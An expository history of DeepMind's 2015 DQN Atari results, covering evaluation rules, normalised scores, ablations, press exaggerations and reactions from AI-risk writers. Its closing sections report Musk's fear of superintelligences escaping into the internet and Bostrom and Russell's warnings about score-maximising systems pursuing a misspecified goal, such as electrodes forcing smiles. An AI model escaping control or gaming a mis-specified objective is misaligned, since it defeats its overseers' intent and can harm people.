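The 49 games were those with published results from earlier learning methods. Mnih and colleagues chose the settings by an informal search on five games (*Pong*, *Breakout*, *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Beam Rider*) and kept the same settings for the other 44. They thought a systematic search might have given better results, but it would have needed too much computing. Bellemare's group had recommended reporting results on games not used for tuning, but DeepMind included its five tuning games in the headline figures.

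In the abstract, Mnih and colleagues write that DQN received only the pixels and the game score. Their methods section adds that it also received the number of valid actions and, in games with a life counter, the number of lives left. During training, the program treated a lost life as the end of the game. The target for a final move contains no future rewards, so this teaches the program to avoid losing lives, even in games that don't deduct points for it. The help is small, and a human player can usually see the remaining lives on the screen, but the abstract leaves out this knowledge about the games.

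DeepMind tested each trained network by having it play 30 games of at most five minutes each. The program did nothing for up to 30 moves at the start of each game, so that the games would not all begin from the same point. On average, one move in twenty was random, or one every 1.3 seconds at 15 decisions a second.

The human tester played on the same emulator at normal speed and could not pause, save or reload a game. Mnih and colleagues turned the sound off because the program received none. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times, for at most five minutes each time. The human score is the average of these plays.

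A player that moved at random set the lower reference point. It chose a new action ten times a second, because a person can press the fire button only about that fast. Mnih and colleagues also tested a random player that chose 60 times a second. This changed DQN's normalised score by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN was far ahead of the human tester in all six.

### The scores

The *human-normalised score* puts these three results on one scale:

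$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In *Breakout*, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN therefore beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat it by 30.1, a ratio of 1,327%. Subtracting the random score matters in games such as *Fishing Derby*, where random play scored −91.7, the tester 5.5 and DQN −0.8. Dividing DQN's score by the tester's would give a negative number, although DQN had closed 94% of the gap between random play and the tester.

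Mnih and colleagues report that DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods in 43 of the 49 games and reached more than 75% of the human score, their bar for human level, in 29. The table below gives selected results, with the raw scores that van Hasselt and colleagues reprinted.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | 2015 DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Video Pinball* | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
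| *Boxing* | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| *Freeway* | 0 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 102% |
| *H.E.R.O.* | 1,027 | 25,763 | 19,950 | 77% |
| *River Raid* | 1,339 | 13,513 | 8,316 | 57% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DQN reached 100% of the tester's score in 23 of the 49 games, just under half. It scored between 75% and 100% in six more: *Enduro*, *Fishing Derby*, *Up and Down*, *Ice Hockey*, *Q\*bert* and *H.E.R.O.* It scored below 50% in 12 games, and below 10% in five of those. In *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, the news story that *Nature* published on the same day, Gibney (2015) wrote that the computer could beat a professional player in more than half of the games. The count passes half only if it includes the six games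 between 75% and 100%, in which DQN scored lower than the tester.

Mnih and colleagues were a little generous in naming *River Raid*, *Boxing* and *Enduro* as examples of the varied games in which DQN excels, because its 57% in *River Raid* is below the paper's own threshold. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) repeat all three examples in *From Pixels to Actions*, on Google's research blog.

The five tuning games did not change the overall results much. DQN passed 100% in four of them and scored 26% in the fifth, *Seaquest*. In the other 44 games, it reached 75% in 25 and 100% in 19, nearly the same shares as in all 49.

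The highest percentages deserve less weight. In *Video Pinball* the tester scored only 6% more than random play, so the human-normalised score divides by a very small number. DQN scored about two and a half times as much as the tester, a good result that the normalised score of 2,539% exaggerates. The same problem affects *Boxing*, where the tester scored 4.3 points. A later paper, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, gives a human score of 12.1 for *Boxing*, which would put DQN's 71.8 at about 600%. The mean over all 49 games was 241%, but *Video Pinball*, *Boxing* and *Breakout* supply almost half of the total, and the mean of the other 46 is about 136%. The median, 93.5%, is a fairer summary and supports the claim of a level "comparable" to the tester's, although results varied widely between games.

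The human reference scores had also changed since 2013. DeepMind's 2013 paper and its 2015 article share seven games:

| Game | Human, 2013 | Human, 2015 | 2013 DQN | 2015 DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 31 | 32 | 168 | 401 |
| *Pong* | −3 | 9 | 20 | 19 |
| *Enduro* | 368 | 310 | 470 | 302 |
| *Beam Rider* | 7,456 | 5,775 | 4,092 | 6,846 |
| *Space Invaders* | 3,690 | 1,652 | 581 | 1,976 |
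| *Q\*bert* | 18,900 | 13,455 | 1,952 | 10,596 |
| *Seaquest* | 28,010 | 20,182 | 1,705 | 5,286 |

Between 2013 and 2015, DQN improved greatly in five games, by a factor of five in *Q\*bert*. But the human score fell in five of the seven games, and in *Space Invaders* it fell by more than half. The 2015 DQN counts as better than human in *Beam Rider* and *Space Invaders*, but it would have scored below the 2013 player in both. The 2013 human score was a median, while the 2015 score was an average over games of at most five minutes, and the time limit probably explains part of the drop. It also seems to explain why DQN's score in *Enduro* went down, since Mnih and colleagues note that games without the limit gave higher *Enduro* scores. Still, "human level" in this literature means the level of one person on certain days under certain rules, and a different person or rule can change whether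 DQN reaches it in a given game.

The error bars in the *Nature* article show how much the program's score varied over its 30 test games, but not the differences between training runs. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe evaluating the network every million steps and keeping the best version as the final network, so a drop in score late in training would not show in the result.

DQN faced a harsher test within months. Up to 30 idle moves change the opening of a game very little, so a program could in principle do well by remembering a good sequence of moves. Nair and colleagues at DeepMind therefore took 100 positions per game from a human expert's play, started the program from each, and let it play for up to 30 minutes. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN's median fell from 93.5% to 47.5% under these conditions. A count from their table shows that it reached 100% in 14 games instead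 of 23, and 75% in 19 instead of 29. DQN still scored 1,149% on *Breakout*, but it fell from 2,539% to slightly below random play on *Video Pinball* and from 112% to 16% on *Tutankham*. Unfamiliar starting positions don't account for the whole drop, because the longer games and a new set of human scores also contributed. But the drop does show how much the figure of 29 games depended on short games with nearly fixed openings.

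### Removing the parts one at a time

Mnih and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. They trained DQN with both replay and the target network, with each alone, and with neither. A fifth version kept both but replaced the deep network with a single linear layer, so its Q-values were weighted sums of the pixels. They trained each version for 10 million frames instead of 50 million, at three learning rates. They tested each version every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score.

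| Game | Full DQN | No target network | No replay | Neither | Linear layer instead of deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| *Enduro* | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 | 62 |
| *River Raid* | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 | 2,347 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 | 657 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 | 301 |

Replay mattered more than the target network in four of the five games. Without it, the *Breakout* score dropped from 317 to 10, and Kumaran and Hassabis reasonably called the effect of disabling it a "severe deterioration". The target network helped a good deal in *River Raid* but less in *Breakout* and *Enduro*. In *Seaquest*, removing it did more damage than removing replay. The version with replay but no target network, which is the closest to the 2013 design apart from its larger network, already worked quite well.

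Without either device, the deep network learned little. It scored 3 in *Breakout* and 1,453 in *River Raid*, barely above the 1,339 of random play. This supports the pessimism before 2013 about training large neural networks with plain Q-learning. The linear layer, which had both devices, did no better in *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*. It scored 657 in *Seaquest*, almost the same as the 665 that the best of Bellemare's linear learners had reached with hand-designed features. The high scores therefore came from combining the deep network with both devices.

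These experiments cover only five games, three of which DeepMind had also used for tuning. DeepMind had chosen the settings for the complete program, so a version with a part missing might have done better with different settings. Testing three learning rates allows for this only partly. This hardly matters for replay in *Breakout* and *Enduro*, where the gaps are very large, but it might matter for the target network in *Space Invaders*, where the program scored 1,089 with it and 826 without it.

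### The tunnel in Breakout

In *Breakout* the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Mnih and colleagues highlight how DQN learned to clear a narrow tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball up through it, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and knocked out many bricks without further help from the paddle. They call this strategy optimal and "relatively long-term". Nobody had programmed the strategy or shown it to the network.

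The program did not need to plan ahead as a person would. It has no model of the ball's path and does not try out future moves before choosing one. During training, the ball sometimes breaks through at the side by accident, and a rapid series of points follows. Q-learning passes the value of those points back to the screens shortly before the breakthrough, and then to the moves that lead to such screens. The points arrive soon enough for this to work, within the nearly seven seconds of future play that the program takes into account.

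A plot of the network's predictions during one game fits this account. While the program clears the lowest row of bricks, the predicted value is about 17, with a small peak each time a brick falls. The value climbs to about 21 just before the ball breaks through to the top, and to more than 23 once the ball is through. The first rise comes before any extra points, because the network had learned to assign a higher value to a nearly finished tunnel than to an intact wall. With clipped rewards, a value of 17 corresponds to knocking out a brick roughly every six decisions for as long as the game lasts, and a value of 23 to one every four or five.

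A second plot, from *Pong*, shows the values of individual actions. When the ball is approaching DQN's paddle but still far off, every action has a value of about 0.7, because there is time to correct any move. When the ball is close and the paddle is too low, the value of "up" stays high while that of "down" falls to −0.9, close to the reward of −1 for losing the point. After the paddle returns the ball, the values climb towards 1 until the opponent misses. These values make sense, at least for the few seconds of play that the plot covers.

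For *Space Invaders* the team recorded the activity of the 512 units just before the output over two hours of play, then used t-SNE to plot the records on a flat map with similar ones close together. Screens that looked alike mostly landed near each other. So did some that looked different but had similar expected future scores, such as screens near the end of a level with and without the orange bunkers, which by then hardly matter. The network gave high values both to full screens of enemies and to nearly empty ones, because it had learned that clearing a screen brings a new wave. When the team added 30 minutes of a person's play to the map, the human screens formed similar patterns and partly overlapped with DQN's own. The team took this as a sign that what the network had learned also applied to situations its own play had not produced. The map is suggestive evidence at best, because reducing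 512 numbers to two dimensions loses a lot of detail.

Kumaran and Hassabis go further than the article. They write that such far-sighted strategies let DQN achieve the maximum attainable score, and they give the tunnel as their example. DQN averaged 401 in *Breakout*, less than half the score of 825 that Hausknecht's group had found on a website for Atari players, though the five-minute limit may have cut some of DQN's games short.

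The predicted values were also too high in all 49 games when Van Hasselt and colleagues compared them with the discounted rewards that the finished networks collected. The cause is the maximum in the Q-learning target. Suppose a screen allows 18 actions, each truly worth 10, and the network's estimates are off by random amounts between −1 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 0.9 too high, and the program uses that one in its target. The error then passes into the estimates for earlier screens.

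If all the values rose by the same amount, the program would still choose the same moves. The overestimates were uneven, however, and in *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor* the scores collapsed during training just as the estimates shot up. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that much of the instability which researchers had put down to off-policy learning with neural networks was really this bias. Their evidence is a small change to the program, called Double DQN. The main network picks the best next action, and the target network supplies its value:

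$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

When the main network overrates an action by chance, the older weights will often give that action a lower value. Using the older weights to value the main network's chosen action, with the same settings as DQN, raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, and the score on *Asterix* from 70% to 180%. The 2015 DQN had therefore not reached the limit of its basic design.

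### Schmidhuber's objection

In the abstract of the *Nature* article, Mnih and colleagues write that reinforcement learning had previously been limited to "domains in which useful features can be handcrafted" or to fully observed problems with few inputs. They also call DQN the first artificial agent capable of "learning to excel at a diverse array of challenging tasks". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, disputed the abstract in 2015 and listed earlier related work.

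One counterexample comes from Schmidhuber's own laboratory. In *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber (2015) recalls that his group trained large recurrent networks from scratch in 2013 to drive simulated cars from video images. A recurrent network takes its earlier activity as an input, which gives it a memory, whereas DQN receives only the last four images. The group found the weights by artificial evolution rather than Q-learning.

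The objection succeeds against the abstract's first claim, that earlier learners were confined to hand-made features or small problems. The car network learned from video without hand-designed features, and a view of the road does not show the full state of a race. Hausknecht's group had also evolved networks that played Atari games from raw pixels, and DeepMind had compared DQN with them in 2013 but left them out of the comparison in 2015. Mnih and colleagues cite two more precedents, a 2005 method for training neural networks on Q-values and a 2010 method that added deep networks for images. Martin Riedmiller worked on both and co-wrote the *Nature* article. Mnih and colleagues correctly note that the 2005 method trained its networks afresh hundreds of times, which is too slow for large ones, and that in DQN the reward shapes the image-processing layers throughout training. These differences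 explain why DQN was better, but they don't support the abstract's claim.

The claim that DQN was the first agent to excel at many tasks is harder to refute with the car network, which learned only one. Playing many games with one method was not new, though. Bellemare's linear learners had done it on 55 Atari games, and Hausknecht's group had done it too. The claim therefore depends on the word "excel". Bellemare's learners failed to beat players that learn nothing in 15 of their 55 games, while DQN matched or beat a professional tester in 23 of 49. Mnih and colleagues could have defended the narrower claim that DQN was the first program to play about half of a large and varied set of games as well as a practised human, learning from the screen with one method and one group of settings.

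## How DeepMind and Google presented the results, 2014 to 2015

News of Google's purchase of DeepMind came out on 26 January 2014, 38 days after the first DQN paper appeared online. Mostly specialists had read the paper, but over the next year Google's chief executive, DeepMind's founders and the press described the Atari program to a much larger public, often in broader terms than the experiments justified.

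### The sale to Google

The news site Re/code broke the story of Google's purchase of DeepMind and put the price at $400 million. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quotes its report that Google confirmed the deal but declined to give a price. Re/code's unnamed sources said the purchase was largely a way to acquire talent and that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had led it himself. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of $400 million to $500 million. *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), a profile of Hassabis from *MIT Technology Review*, gives £400 million, or about $650 million at the time, and Gibney gives the same figure in pounds. Some reporters may have confused the currencies, since the figure of 400 million appears in both dollars and pounds. Gibney also reports that DeepMind had grown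 from 80 researchers to 140 by February 2015.

There is less evidence about how far the Atari program prompted the sale. According to *Google's Intelligence Designer*, Google bought the company shortly after it demonstrated software that taught itself to play video games. The most detailed account is a second-hand one from the travel blog View from the Wing. In 2013, it says, Page was on a private jet with Elon Musk and the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek when they looked at an update from Hassabis about a program that had found the tunnel strategy in *Breakout*, and the clip caught Page's interest. This fits Re/code's report that Page led the deal. If the account is accurate, a private demonstration probably influenced the sale more than the paper, which came out only five weeks before it.

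Google also reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, attributed this to two people familiar with the deal. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* described the board as a reported condition of the sale, and its writer had "no idea" what it would mean in practice. Some years later, *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* published more detail, which 9to5Google summarises. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave the ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities roughly as broad as a person's) that DeepMind might build.

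These accounts come from unnamed people, so the exact terms are uncertain. If the accounts are roughly right, DeepMind's founders were bargaining over control of a general AI when their published program could beat one person at three Atari games. The founders evidently took the company's long-term aim seriously, but the contract is not evidence of how close DQN had come to it.

### Larry Page at TED

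On 19 March 2014 the broadcaster Charlie Rose interviewed Page at the TED conference in Vancouver and asked where DeepMind fitted into Google. Page (2014), in *Where's Google going next?*, answered that Google had come to DeepMind through search. He said Google wanted computers that understood what people were asking for, so it used machine learning to improve speech recognition, then tried it on YouTube videos, where the software discovered cats "just by itself". He said DeepMind was doing something similar with video games, and showed a video.

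Page said that the program received the pixels, the controls and the score. "It's learned to play all of these games with superhuman performance," he said, and he stressed that it was the "same program". During a clip of *Boxing*, he said that it had learned to pin its opponent down and was scoring point after point. He asked the audience to imagine this kind of intelligence applied to their schedules.

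By then DeepMind had published results for only seven games, and the 2013 DQN had beaten the human player in three of them. *Boxing* was not among the seven, but the scores later published in *Nature* showed that Page was right about it. He may have meant only the games in his video. But most listeners would have thought he meant Atari games in general, and that claim was still false a year later, when DQN matched or beat the human tester in 23 of 49 games.

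"Same program" was half true, because DeepMind used the same learning algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each. Page went further at the end of this part of the interview, when he called the example exciting because "it's one program that can do a lot of different things". A listener who hadn't read the paper would probably not have guessed that each game had its own network. Page also described the learning as unsupervised, which specialists would dispute. They use that word for learning without labels or rewards, as in the YouTube experiment, but DQN learns from the score.

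In *Dispatch from TED*, a report from Vancouver for *Fortune*, Lashinsky (2014) wrote that Page "didn't break any new ground". The report covered Page's internet balloons and self-driving cars but did not mention DeepMind. Nine months later, *Google's Intelligence Designer* repeated Page's praise for the technology and described the games as played "to a super-human level".

### The launch in February 2015

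Google announced the *Nature* article on its research blog on 25 February 2015, and DeepMind's researchers gave interviews about it. In the article, Mnih and colleagues describe a single algorithm with a wide range of competencies as "a central goal of general artificial intelligence" that had eluded earlier efforts. On the blog, Kumaran and Hassabis present DQN as the first "general purpose learning agent" of its kind. They describe its training as *end-to-end*, meaning that one network learns to turn screen images into moves without any hand-built stage in between. They emphasise that DQN worked "out of the box" on all the games with the same architecture and settings, but they do not mention that DeepMind trained it from scratch for each game.

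In interviews, Hassabis was more cautious about timing. In Popular Science's *Google’s New AI Plays Atari Games As Well As You Can*, he called smart, general-purpose machines the ultimate goal, said they were "many decades off", and described DQN as "the first significant rung of the ladder". When Choi asked him, in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*, whether Atari was a step towards machines taking over the world, he said no. He agreed with Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, that there were risks, but thought any technology to worry about was "many many decades away".

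The ladder is a useful image, but it implies that later steps would build on DQN, which the experiments could not show. Someone could accept every score in the *Nature* article and still think that general intelligence would need quite different methods.

DeepMind's most frequent example was a travel planner. Kumaran and Hassabis imagine telling the Google app, "plan me a great backpacking trip through Europe!" and Hassabis told reporters that such a program might book all the flights and hotels by itself. People would like to hand over this task, but it is a poor fit for the method. DQN had at most 18 actions to choose from, a score that changed as it played, and an emulator in which it could easily make 50 million decisions per game. A trip planner has to understand a sentence, choose among thousands of bookings and wait weeks to find out whether the traveller was happy, and each failed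 attempt would spoil someone's holiday. Kumaran and Hassabis do not explain how to get from Atari games to trip planning. Hassabis also suggested more modest uses, such as improving search, translation and smartphone apps.

He also compared DQN with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and with Watson, IBM's program for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He told Choi that programmers and chess grandmasters had put their knowledge into Deep Blue, which carried out its task without learning, whereas DQN learned from the ground up. The contrast was fair, but it made DQN look newer than a comparison with TD-Gammon would have, since TD-Gammon had taught itself backgammon in the early 1990s.

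Koray Kavukcuoglu, the second author of the 2013 paper, made the boldest claim when he told Choi that the system could generalise to any kind of sequential decision-making. This is nearly right in a formal sense, because Q-learning applies to any task that can be described as states, actions and rewards. But the program may not learn to do the task well, and DQN had scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Schmidhuber, who had disputed the *Nature* abstract, said in Communications of the ACM that deep reinforcement learning had so far succeeded in narrow domains where the current input, such as an Atari screen or a Go position, contains everything the program needs to choose its next move. Outside games, an agent sees only a tiny part of the world at any time.

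DeepMind also presented DQN as inspired by the brain. Kumaran and Hassabis call experience replay a "neurobiologically inspired mechanism" and compare it with the hippocampus, a brain structure that rapidly replays recent experiences during rest and sleep. The 2013 paper had justified replay on purely practical grounds, though Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and may well have also thought of it as brain-inspired. The Atari scores show that random samples of stored play help train a network, but not that brains learn by the same rule.

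### What researchers outside DeepMind said

Researchers outside the company were mostly impressed, and their praise tended to be more specific than Google's. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta, told Gibney that joining deep learning with reinforcement learning was "a big deal". He valued games as a way to break the very hard problem of understanding the mind into parts that researchers can study. Nathan Sprague of James Madison University, who had built his own version of the algorithm, found it "surprising and pretty impressive" that one system could learn several games without adjustments for each. He also thought the approach might help robots learn from their surroundings. He considered AI largely irrelevant to how neurons are connected but useful for thinking about the principles by which brains compute.

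In *HAL wins*, an Associated Press report, Borenstein (2015) quoted two more researchers. Sebastian Thrun of Stanford University called the work "very impressive" and "just the beginning". Emma Brunskill of Carnegie Mellon University said that it brought researchers closer to general-purpose agents that "work well at learning a large range of tasks", whereas earlier programs had managed only chess or *Jeopardy!* Her wording fits the experiment closely, because she credits the agent with learning many tasks without suggesting that one trained program had mastered them all.

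*Nature* published a commentary by Schölkopf, *Learning to see and act*, beside the article. He points out, as the Google blog does not, that DeepMind trained each system on data from one game, while the knowledge built into the design was essentially the same for all 49. He calls the adaptability impressive, and he admires the engineering all the more because the main methods were decades old. He attributes the results to deep networks, which can represent complicated Q-values better than earlier formulas could. This takes considerable computing power and a great deal of data, which the emulator can supply without limit. He suggests that video games may be a better model of the real world than chess.

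Schölkopf raises several questions that DQN left open. Most statistical theory assumes independent examples, but an agent that collects its own data does not have them, so nobody could prove that the method works. He also asks whether statistical associations are enough. DQN learns which screens tend to come before points, but not that certain pixels form an alien, or that the alien causes the player to lose a life. A program that learns only associations can become "superstitious" and treat a coincidence as a cause, and it may fail when the characters in a game look or behave differently. Finally, animals learn about their surroundings even without reward, and Schölkopf asks whether machines could do this too. He does not test any of these possibilities, but other researchers could check the prediction about changed appearances by altering a game.

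Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the Australian research centre NICTA, wrote the most sceptical of the early responses. Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, called the *Nature* article groundbreaking, but recalled that TD-Gammon's success twenty years earlier had not carried over to other board games. He thought deep learning suited tasks that people do without much thought, such as recognising a cat or playing an arcade game. He found it much less clear whether it would be good at high-level reasoning, such as proving difficult theorems or scheduling an airline's planes. He expected a backlash within a few years, particularly if more start-ups sold for hundreds of millions of dollars.

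Walsh's doubts are about deep learning as a whole, and Atari scores could not confirm or refute them. He writes that such networks take thousands of processors and that nobody could train them at home, but this is wrong for DQN, which Choi reports ran on a single desktop computer with a graphics chip.

### What DeepMind conceded

At the launch, Hassabis told reporters that DQN was in some ways not even as smart as a toddler, because it could not transfer what it had learned from one situation to another and had no grasp of abstract concepts. He said it did poorly at *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Montezuma's Revenge* because those games required planning further ahead. He also declined to call it creative, saying that it had figured out "something that already existed in the world" and that real creativity would mean inventing its own game.

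Mnih told Choi that the program learns "essentially by pressing keys randomly" and then works out when this leads to high scores. Gibney writes that DeepMind might next give the program a memory that would let it apply what it has learned to new tasks, and a way to break problems into smaller ones, as people do.

Mnih told reporters that DQN had found a strategy in *Seaquest* that the game's makers had never considered. The submarine could keep its oxygen from running out by staying near the surface. Popular Science quotes him as saying that the team first thought this was bad, because the program stopped collecting points when it did so. DQN's final score in *Seaquest* was far below the tester's, so the strategy was odd but not a good way to play. The tunnel in *Breakout* is a much better example of a surprising strategy, because it raised the score.

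Hassabis also said that the program could "learn and adapt to unexpected things". That is true during training, when a network adjusts to whatever the game does, but much less true of a finished network, which does not learn. Later in 2015, DeepMind researchers tested the trained networks in longer games that started from unfamiliar positions, and the median score fell by half.

DeepMind's next targets were games from the 1990s, some in three dimensions. Hassabis said the company planned to master *StarCraft* and *Civilization* at some point. Both are strategy games in which a decision can bring a reward many minutes later, so they would test the weakness he had just described.

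### How 75% of a tester became better than humans

Kumaran and Hassabis correctly repeated the *Nature* article's claim of 29 games above the 75% mark, as did Popular Science. Choi came close, but he left out the random-play baseline and wrote of 75% of the tester's own score. Borenstein wrote that the program "did better than humans in 29 out of 49 games", and Gibney made much the same mistake. The mistake adds only six games, but it implies that the program beat the tester in most games, when it did so in slightly fewer than half.

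Borenstein also reported that DQN did 26 times better than humans in video pinball. He seems to have read the human-normalised score of 2,539% as a ratio of points.

Reporters made a bigger mistake about how long DQN practiced. Gibney wrote that it mastered a range of games after "several hours" on each. When London's Victoria and Albert Museum held an exhibition about the future in 2018, its *Interview with DeepMind* said the program could play many games better than a human after just a few hours of practice. In the *Nature* experiments, each network had more than 900 hours of play, against the tester's two. Even on a fast emulator, this took about two weeks per game, according to Choi. The mistake matters to readers judging how intelligent the program was, because it makes DQN seem to learn about as fast as a person when it needed more than 400 times as much practice.

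### Three meanings of "general"

Much of the disagreement about DQN came from the word "general". It could mean that the same method learns many tasks, that one trained network performs many tasks, or that learning one task helps a program with another. People often switched between these meanings without noticing.

The *Nature* article gives good evidence that one method could learn a good many Atari games, including games that DeepMind had not used for tuning. But every game ran on the same console, with the same joystick and screen size, reward clipping suited some games better than others, and DQN fell short of the 75% mark in 20 games. Kumaran and Hassabis's hopes for climate science, physics, medicine and genomics went well beyond this evidence. The phrase "general purpose learning agent" is defensible within those limits, and it fits Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent, which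 was familiar at DeepMind but unknown to most of the public.

**One network** would mean a single set of weights that plays many games, which is what Page's "one program that can do a lot of different things" suggests to an ordinary listener. Popular Science likewise described an AI that is "able to play 49 classic Atari 2600 games". DeepMind instead trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, and the networks were not all the same shape because the number of outputs varied with the game. Testing the single-network claim would have required training one network on many games and comparing its scores with those of the separate networks. The 2013 and 2015 papers contain no such experiment.

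To show **transfer**, researchers would have to train a network on some games and then measure whether it learns a new one with less play than an untrained network needs. The *Nature* article did not report this either, and Hassabis conceded that DQN could not do it. Gibney wrote that after mastering one game, the system was "no better at tackling the next". Kumaran and Hassabis begin their blog post by explaining that a person new to *Breakout* learns it quickly because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall. DQN had to work this out from the pixels over weeks of play, and then start again from random weights for *Pong*.

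## How writers on AI risk read the Atari results, 2014 to 2017

At the 2015 launch, Hassabis told reporters that any AI worth worrying about was many decades away. Several writers on AI risk were less calm, and took DeepMind's results as a sign that the field was moving fast, that one learning method could master many kinds of task, and that a machine built to maximise a score may do things its makers do not want. The results support these inferences to very different degrees.

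### How fast the field was moving

In November 2014 Elon Musk posted a comment on the website Edge, which Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind* reproduces. He wrote that progress in AI, excluding narrow AI, was "incredibly fast", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. He expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. He added that the leading companies recognised the danger, but that it remained to be seen whether they could stop bad superintelligences from escaping into the internet.

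Musk's comment does not mention Atari, but DeepMind had published little else by then that a general reader might have heard of, apart from a neural network with an external memory, unveiled a few weeks earlier. Musk was relying on what he had seen privately as an investor, so his readers could not check the claim. He also did not say what would count as seriously dangerous. His ten-year limit passed in November 2024, and no superintelligence had escaped by then.

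The published scores show fast progress of a narrower kind. The 2015 DQN scored far higher than the 2013 version in most of the games both played, and within months Double DQN raised the median score again.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, used this trend to make testable forecasts. In January 2017 he noted that his earlier forecast of the best median Atari score had come true, and suggested that more work on extrapolating short-term progress would be worthwhile. He then forecast with 80% confidence that the best median at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500% of the human tester's level, for a single system playing roughly 49 to 57 games with one set of settings. This is a much better test of the speed of progress than Musk's remark, but the median puts no limit on how long a program may practise. It also doesn't reflect how badly a program does at its worst games, so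 a program could score 500% and still get nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The most quoted reaction came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, and Musk contributed research money, which about 300 groups had applied for by the end of March. That April, Quanta Magazine published an interview with Russell, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). It describes how DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, and quotes Russell: "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed."

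The magazine, not Russell, wrote that the program beat humans "in a matter of hours". The program actually practised each game for about 38 days without a break. Russell's comparison still holds, since a baby who could play *Breakout* at 38 days old would be astonishing. But a baby is learning many things at once during those weeks, while each DQN network learned only one game.

### Whether the method would carry over

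Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), spoke about machine intelligence at the TED conference in 2015. In Amara's transcript of the talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he contrasted older AI, which programmers filled with knowledge by hand, with programs that learn from raw data much as an infant does. He said the result was AI "not limited to one domain", and that the same system could learn to translate between any pair of languages or to play "any computer game on the Atari console".

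If Bostrom's claim was about results, it was wrong, since DQN had scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. He may have meant only that researchers could train the program on any game, which is true but doesn't show that it would learn to play. He also used "same system" for both DQN and translation programs, but translation programs learned from sentences that people had already translated, without any score or trial and error. They shared with DQN the general technique of adjusting a neural network's weights to reduce an error. His broader point, that learning from data was replacing hand-written knowledge, is much better supported.

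Bostrom then cautioned that AI was "still nowhere near" a human's ability to learn and plan across domains. He based his timing on a survey of experts rather than on DeepMind's results. The median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, made a stronger claim in its write-up of the talk. Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, reported that Bostrom expected artificial *superintelligence* by 2040 or 2050.

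Russell told Quanta Magazine that DQN "just doesn't get it" in some games, those that required thinking many steps ahead in terms of single joystick moves. A person at a locked door thinks "unlock the door" and works out that this means fetching the key, but DQN had no such larger actions to plan with. Russell estimated that a person performs about 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime, and that his trip to the conference where he gave the interview took 1.3 billion. Nobody plans these one by one. A traveller decides to book a flight and then take a taxi, and works out the details when they are needed.

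This diagnosis fits the scores, since DQN looked only a few seconds ahead and did worst in games where rewards came much later.

Russell added that there were two or three unsolved problems of this sort, and that if researchers solved them all, it was not clear to him that any major obstacle would remain before human-level AI. Here he disagreed with sceptics such as Schmidhuber, who stressed how little of the world a game-playing program has to deal with. The Atari results could not settle the disagreement, because the failure of a program without larger actions at certain games does not show that adding such actions, and solving the one or two other problems, would be enough for tasks outside games.

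### An agent that maximises a score

Russell thought the most convincing argument for danger was that people might build a system that is extremely good at maximising a quantity that "isn't quite right". He used DQN as an example of the ordinary arrangement, in which a system receives a score and learns to increase it. Bostrom made the same argument in his talk, using what he called cartoon cases. In one, an AI with the goal of making people smile might at first tell jokes, and later, once it was powerful enough, fix electrodes to their faces.

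DQN's designers wanted high scores, but reward clipping trained it to score often, which in *Ms. Pac-Man* does not always produce the highest score. This mismatch between the training objective and the designers' goal is mild, because they chose reward clipping knowingly as a simplification and could see in the results that it hurt performance.

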